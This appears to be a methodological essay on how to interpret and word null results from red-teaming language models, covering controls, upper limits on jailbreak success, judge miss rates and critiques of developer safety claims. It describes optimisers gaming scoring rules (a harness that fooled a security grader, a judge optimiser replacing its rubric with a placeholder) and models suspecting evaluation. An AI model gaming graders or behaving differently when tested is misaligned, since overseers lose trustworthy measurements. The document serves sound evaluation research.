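Across 150 tasks, the attacker beat 8 to 26 per cent of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. The unbeaten rubrics fall into two groups, which should have different statuses.

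One group consisted of 45 rubrics written directly from the honesty requirements. The attacker beat none of them, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 6 per cent on its success rate. On the same tasks it beat a deliberately poor rubric 64 per cent of the time, which serves as a positive control. But the verifier relied on the same requirements as the rubrics, so a mistake in the requirements could hide a successful attack. Qin and colleagues warn that observing no exploits is not evidence of zero risk.

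The other unbeaten group came from 25 tasks whose questions rest on a false premise, where the attacker never beat a rubric written by any of three models. The researchers call these tasks non-discriminating because they don't separate good rubrics from bad. They ran the poor rubric only on 45 hard tasks, chosen because rubrics often failed there, so the false-premise tasks have no such control. The next step is to run the poor rubric on them too. If the attacker beats it, its failures against the other rubrics are evidence that those rubrics are sound. If it can't beat the poor rubric either, the evaluator should replace the tasks.

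### Perfect scores that are artefacts

A perfect score can mean that an optimiser has beaten the scoring rule. One variant of the search by Yu and colleagues produced a harness that scored 100 per cent for working code and 100 per cent for security on the 30 search tasks. The original harness had achieved both on only 46.7 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers read the code the new harness produced, they found it was not secure.

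The researchers kept the harness from tampering with the grader by running every evaluation in an isolated container and restoring the scoring files after each edit. The weak point was the rule for accepting new versions. The language model proposing changes could see the grader's raw error messages on 30 tasks, and the search kept any version that did not reduce the share of working code on those same tasks.

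This run should be recorded as a search that beat the scoring rule. The real security objective needs a test on other tasks, because an established method run for comparison raised security by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a cruder case from a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human reviewers. The optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

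Wahi recommends canary cases, tests that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A red team with a null result needs the reverse, and can add a few replies from attacks known to have succeeded to the judge's queue. If the judge misses them, the null result cannot be trusted.

### When a null result expires

A null result for a fixed model, attack and judge remains true, but it no longer supports a claim about current robustness once any of the three changes.

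A new model version needs a new test even if the change looks small. On the two attack families used against all three models, Franco measured a success rate of 2.7 per cent on Fable 5 and 8.2 per cent on its successor, Fable 5.1. PAP succeeded about 18 times as often on the newer model, but TAP's success rate on requests involving child safety fell by nearly half.

Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may come from a better attack. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show whether it does, but Franco has not done this. Evaluators who change both the target and the attack should also run the new attack on the old target, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the model has become less safe.

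A new attack, such as the ones AI agents have developed, leaves the old result true but makes it less relevant. Rerunning everything for each new attack would take too many resources, so a team can first try the attack on controls that the old search failed to beat. If it beats some of them, the most important null results need retesting.

Changing the verifier can affect the result more than changing the attack. Qin and colleagues scored the same 45 attack answers with three verifiers and got attack success rates of 33, 67 and 76 per cent. When they changed the attacker instead, the new one beat 15 rubrics, compared with 16 for the original. They could not establish which verifier was most accurate, so the first rate may be too low or the other two too high.

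Checking all the answers again cost only $2.99, so it is worth saving every output from a search, including those the judge marked as failures. Franco's five judges saw only replies that an earlier scorer had flagged, so even a better panel could not recover successes that the scorer missed. If the old judge also guided the optimiser, the team has to run the search again, because a different judge would have led it to different candidates.

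### Whether known weaknesses should come first

A developer with 620 confirmed failures might reasonably ask why they should spend money testing objectives nobody has beaten. Fixing a known weakness prevents a harm that attackers can already cause, while another search may find nothing.

Whether to repair a known weakness or search for a new one depends on how harmful each would be and how likely the search is to succeed. If a repair costs the same as a search with a 39 per cent chance of finding a new weakness, the search is the better use of the money only if the new weakness would be at least 2.6 times as harmful as the known one. If the objective has a 10 per cent chance of being beatable and the search has a q1 of 10 per cent, the chance of finding a weakness is 1 per cent and the ratio rises to 100. Both ratios are too low if repairing the new weakness would cost extra.

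The objection therefore holds for most unbeaten objectives with modest stakes. It is much weaker for something like a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, which thousands of people could use once one person found it. A sensible compromise is to repair severe known weaknesses first and reserve a fixed share of the budget for the few unbeaten objectives where a single success would be disastrous.

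The two kinds of work also overlap, because a team has to attack a model again after repairing it. In the 1,000-candidate example, the red team would fix whatever let the 40 candidates through and then rerun all 1,000, not just those 40. The next search for a universal jailbreak would naturally start from any that still work.

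## How to word a negative red-teaming result

A status record lists what a team knows about each objective, but most people will see only one sentence of it, in a summary or a news story. That sentence can mislead even if it is true. For example, "No universal jailbreak found" could be true after a month of expert attacks or after an afternoon in which the software kept crashing.

### Building the sentence

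A full report of a null result includes the target and its version, the objective, the judge, the threat model, and the search method. It also includes the budget with its units, the number of successes and trials, the control result, the upper limit on the success rate, the date, and what the team did not try. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend reporting failed attacks with the search that produced them, because numbers from unspecified searches are hard to compare across studies.

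Take the red team with the 1,000 candidates, and suppose its set held 100 disallowed requests. If the team ran no control, it could write:

> On 1–5 June 2026, we tested version 3.2 of the assistant, with its safeguards on, against an outsider who can send only single messages in English. We assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random and sent each with the same 100 disallowed requests. According to an automated judge, whose miss rate we have not measured, 40 jailbreaks drew at least one disallowed reply and none drew usable answers to more than 75 requests. If the jailbreaks count as independent trials, up to 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks made this way could still draw usable answers to more than 75 requests (95 per cent upper limit). We did not run the search on a target known to be beatable, so we do not know how likely it was to find a weakness. We did not try attacks that adapt to the assistant's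 replies.

With ten control campaigns, the same team could write:

> On 1–5 June 2026, we tried 1,000 random jailbreaks on version 3.2 of the assistant, and none drew usable answers to more than 75 of 100 disallowed requests. Safeguards were on, the attacks were single messages in English, and an automated judge scored the answers. The 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate of such jailbreaks is 0.3 per cent. A separate group planted a weakness in each of 10 copies of the assistant that about one random jailbreak in 400 would exploit, and the same search found it in 9 of them. Finding no such weakness in the real assistant cuts the odds that it has one that common by a factor of about six. If only one jailbreak in 100,000 worked, the search would have had about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. We did not try attacks that adapt to the assistant's replies.

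The search on the real assistant is the same in both versions, but readers can tell only from the second how far to change their minds. The cut is sixfold rather than tenfold because the detection probability is uncertain with only ten controls. The team leaves out its own probability that the assistant is weak so that readers can apply the cut to theirs.

If there is room for only one line, the team should state the number of attempts, the kind of attack and the most important omission: "None of 1,000 random jailbreaks met our standard; we did not try adaptive attacks."

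### Which word the evidence supports

"Not yet tested" is the right description when no search had a better than even chance of finding a successful attack if one existed. It applies to adaptive attacks in both write-ups, and it would apply to the whole objective if the search had succeeded on only one control in ten.

"Unbeaten at this budget" fits the second write-up, which reports a failed search whose chance of success was measured. That chance is unknown for the search in the first write-up, so the team should say "unbeaten by 1,000 random jailbreaks" and add that it ran no control.

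To call the assistant robust, the team needs a named threat model and either a proof or several failed searches, each of which would probably have succeeded against a weak target. Those searches should rest on different assumptions, and people who know how the defence works should have designed at least one of them to beat it. One kind of random search is not nearly enough. A weaker definition of robustness only requires successes to be rarer than a stated rate, and by that definition the team could already call the assistant robust to random jailbreaks at the 0.3 per cent level. It would do better to give the rate and leave out the word "robust", because most readers will assume the stronger meaning.

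| Phrase | What readers will take it to mean | What the team would have to show | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robust to jailbreaks" | No jailbreak works, whoever tries | A proof, or several different searches that would probably have succeeded | "Unbeaten by 1,000 random jailbreaks; the same search beat 9 of 10 controls" |
| "Resists jailbreaks" | The safeguards stop most attacks | Success rates with and without the safeguards, from equally strong attacks | "With safeguards on, successes fell from 300 to 12 in 1,000 attempts" |
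| "No evidence of a jailbreak" | Someone looked properly and found none | How hard they looked, and how often the same search finds a known jailbreak | "Four testers found none in 40 hours; no control" |
| "Could not be broken" | Nobody can break it | A proof covering every permitted attack | "Four testers did not break it in 40 hours" |
| "Held" | Every attack failed completely | No partial successes either, and a list of the attacks | "None of 1,000 jailbreaks passed the 75 per cent bar; the best reached 60" |
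| "As robust as the last version" | Attacks succeed equally often on both | Equally strong attacks and a fair judge on both, with any difference inside a margin set beforehand | "3.0 per cent on both versions, give or take 1.5 points" |

### What developers and testers have written

FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". The words "we ran" properly limit the claim to FAR.AI's own attacks. "Held" is less clear. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, so a model would also have "held" against a jailbreak that worked on 60 per cent of the requests.

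The announcement has good caveats too. It calls the result "not a certificate of safety" and the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It also says of the attacks that FAR.AI "deliberately held some back", which could mean that it didn't run them or that it didn't publish them. The null result would be weaker only if FAR.AI didn't run them.

The subheading of the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* omits these caveats and says that the two models "did not fail once". A reader who took that literally would be surprised by the 620 harmful completions that Franco got from Claude Fable 5 with attacks on single requests. "No universal jailbreak found among 1,500 fixed ones" is about as short and is consistent with both results.

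Redwood Research had to correct its own wording in 2022. It had trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone is injured, and used adversarial training to try to make failures extremely rare. After the paper came out, a team member used the project's own attack tools to write a plainly violent example in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of describing an injury. Random sampling also still found failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer.

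Redwood then added a note to its original announcement saying that the tone had been "too positive". It suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the attacks it had trained on. "Robust to the attacks we trained on" would have been a safer claim. Redwood also said the project had not shown that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain the results.

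Three developers' documents from 2026 show how much the wording still varies. Anthropic (2026) writes in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This is better than "there is no jailbreak" because it gives the result of a search and specifies a severity level. To weigh it, a reader would also need to know who searched, for how long and with what attacks, and whether they found any less severe jailbreaks.

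The same summary calls the model's cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes a similar claim for Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Both claims depend on how robust Fable 5.1 was. In Franco's tests, which used a newer attacker on Fable 5.1, it was easier to beat than Fable 5. In its announcement, FAR.AI objects to comparing models with their predecessors because this can reveal an improvement but not whether a model is secure by a common standard.

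OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the average success rate of attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54.0 per cent on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Naming both versions and both sets of safeguards is good practice, and the 54 per cent works as a positive control because it shows that the attacks can succeed. The 0.2 per cent would be much more useful with the number of attempts. The 95 per cent interval would be about 0.005 to 1.1 per cent for one success in 500 independent attempts, but 0.12 to 0.31 per cent for 20 in 10,000. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had tuned the new safeguards against the same attacker.

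OpenAI has also reported bad news plainly. In a system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for this.

Google's wording was the least informative of the three. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the model card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Unless readers know the thresholds, they can't tell whether the red team succeeded twice or two hundred times. Google also published a separate 217-page report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with sections on how it drew out the model's abilities and on whether the model underperforms when it recognises a test. But the 14-page card should still include the count and the threshold, because some people will read only the card. Mowshowitz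 also found that Google compared the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always did better. Choosing the comparison model before seeing the results would prevent this.

When a null result concerns the model's own conduct rather than jailbreaks, a sentence such as "we observed no sabotage" should also come with the share of test runs in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

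### When two success rates are comparable

Phrases like "comparably robust" depend on comparing attack success rates. In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for such a comparison: the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate measures its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*).

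Their main example breaks the first condition. An earlier paper reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to one Llama 2 model, against 31 per cent for GCG. But Generation Exploitation used the most promising of 392 replies to each request, whereas GCG got a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Even if each try has only a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 tries have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. In their own test on a smaller Llama 2 model, they set the model's replies to be very random and repeated each plain request 50 times, which worked for 83 per cent of requests. A comparison study had reported 88 per cent for its best jailbreak on that model, though with a different judge.

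A report should state how many attempts a success rate covers, as the security company Gray Swan does. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 54 models by the "chance of a break within one attempt". For chemical weapons, it gives 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts would be 51 per cent for the first model and 95 per cent for the second. The real figures are probably lower, because some requests are harder than others. A reader who compared the first model's one-attempt rate with the second's 50-attempt rate, without knowing that the units differed, would greatly overestimate the gap between them.

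The second condition fails if the requests aren't really harmful or the judge makes different errors on different targets. In one published set, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. For the judge, they give a formula:

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

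In their example, attacks succeed half the time and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both systems. But the judge misses more successful attacks on one system, which gives a measured success rate of 46 per cent, and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other, which gives 60 per cent. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

The same conditions apply when comparing two targets on which an attack had no successes. No successes in 100 attempts gives an upper limit of 3 per cent, and none in 10,000 gives 0.03 per cent. The second target was tested more thoroughly, but it may be no safer. The limit also depends on how many real successes the judge catches. Suppose each target faces 1,000 attempts with no recorded successes, and the judge catches 90 per cent of real successes on one and 30 per cent on the other. With no false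 alarms, the upper limits on the true rates are 0.33 and 1 per cent. If the attack has never beaten a control, both zeros may simply be the result of a bad attack.

Two models are not necessarily equally robust even if the same attacks, scored by an equally good judge, never succeed against either. After 1,000 attempts on each, the true attack success rate could be zero for one model and 0.2 per cent for the other, since at 0.2 per cent all 1,000 attempts would still fail 14 per cent of the time.

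Medical researchers have a rule against reporting "we found no significant difference" as "there is no difference". Altman and Bland illustrate it in their complaint about "negative" trials. Under the same rule, red teams can't report "we found no jailbreak" as "there is no jailbreak", or "we found no significant difference between versions" as "the new version is as robust as the old one".

To support a claim that two treatments work equally well, medical researchers choose a margin in advance and collect enough data to show that any difference is smaller. A red team can do the same. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed on the old version of a system and 30 of 1,000 on the new one. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so attacks could succeed about 50 per cent more often on the new version. If the team had set a margin of one point, it could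 not yet call the versions equally robust. To meet that margin with the same 3 per cent success rate on both, it would need about 2,240 attempts on each.

### Kaur's ladder of claims

An evaluator also has to decide how strong a claim one result supports. Kaur offers a scale of claims, from weaker to stronger, for results with no harmful outputs. Each column in the next table is a harm rate that would worry the evaluator, and each entry is the number of independent prompts needed to make the claim. The odds compare that harm rate with a rate half as high.

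| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a 95% upper limit | any | any | any | any |
| The odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

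A laboratory that gets no harmful outputs from AdvBench's 520 prompts can therefore claim a tenfold cut in the odds if the worrying rate is 1 in 100. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, Kaur would have the laboratory report only the upper limit of 1 in 174, instead of saying that it observed no harmful outputs.

The ladder is useful, but its first and third rungs make the same claim. Any number of prompts gives some upper limit on the harm rate, and ten clean prompts give one of 26 per cent, so the first rung is uninformative until the evaluator specifies a number. The third rung specifies one, because a model with the column's harm rate passes less than 5 per cent of the time exactly when the upper limit is below that rate. The evaluator also has to choose the column before the test, and Kaur asks evaluators to register in advance the rate they want to detect. Otherwise, a laboratory worried about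 a rare catastrophe could quote the 1-in-100 column and appear to have reached the top rung.

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, to be filled in once per harm category for each model. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another.

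Twenty-two fields are too many for a short report, and several can go because readers can calculate them from the others. The fields a short report can't do without are:

- the version of the target and the date
- the objective, the threat model and the judge, with the judge's miss rate if known
- the attack method, and what counts as one trial
- the numbers of successes and trials, how many replies the team sampled per prompt, and how far the trials overlap
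- the control and how often the search beat it, or a statement that there was no control
- how often the search would succeed on an acceptably safe target, or an upper limit on that rate
- the kinds of attack within the threat model that the team did not try

Kaur's template has no field for the judge or the date. The upper limit follows from the counts, but the report should state it because few readers will work it out. Some harms are so rare that no feasible number of clean prompts would be sufficient evidence. In Kaur's last field, the laboratory must admit this and name the other evidence it relies on. A short report on catastrophic misuse should keep that field too.

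### Disclosure and hedging

One objection to reporting this much is that it helps attackers. An attacker could use a list of what a team didn't try to decide what to try next, and reporting that a search keeps missing a control may reveal something the developer's own monitoring also misses.

Most of the fields carry little of this risk. Readers need counts, budgets and families of attack, but not a working prompt. An attacker who has read any of the published work on adaptive attacks would learn nothing from "We did not try attacks that adapt to the model's replies." However, the team should keep the details of a blind spot private until the developer has fixed it. Meanwhile, the team can say in the public version that it withheld a finding and whether an independent evaluator has seen it. The team shouldn't call the model robust while withholding the finding.

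The opposite worry is that so many qualifications hide real progress. If a developer spends a year on safeguards and the report reads like a list of excuses, policymakers may conclude that nothing works, and competitors may decide the investment isn't worth making. Kaur shares part of this worry and calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless an "overcorrection". Kaur points to medicine, where early drug approvals treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators demanded larger, pre-registered trials rather than giving up on trials.

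A generic caveat such as "This does not guarantee security" is true of every red-team result, so it can't help a reader tell a good evaluation from a bad one. A specific caveat such as "We tested only single messages in English" helps because it shows what the evaluation covered. Replacing generic caveats with specific ones usually makes the report shorter and leaves room to put the improvement first: "Successful attacks fell from 54 per cent to 0.2 per cent, using the same kind of attacker."
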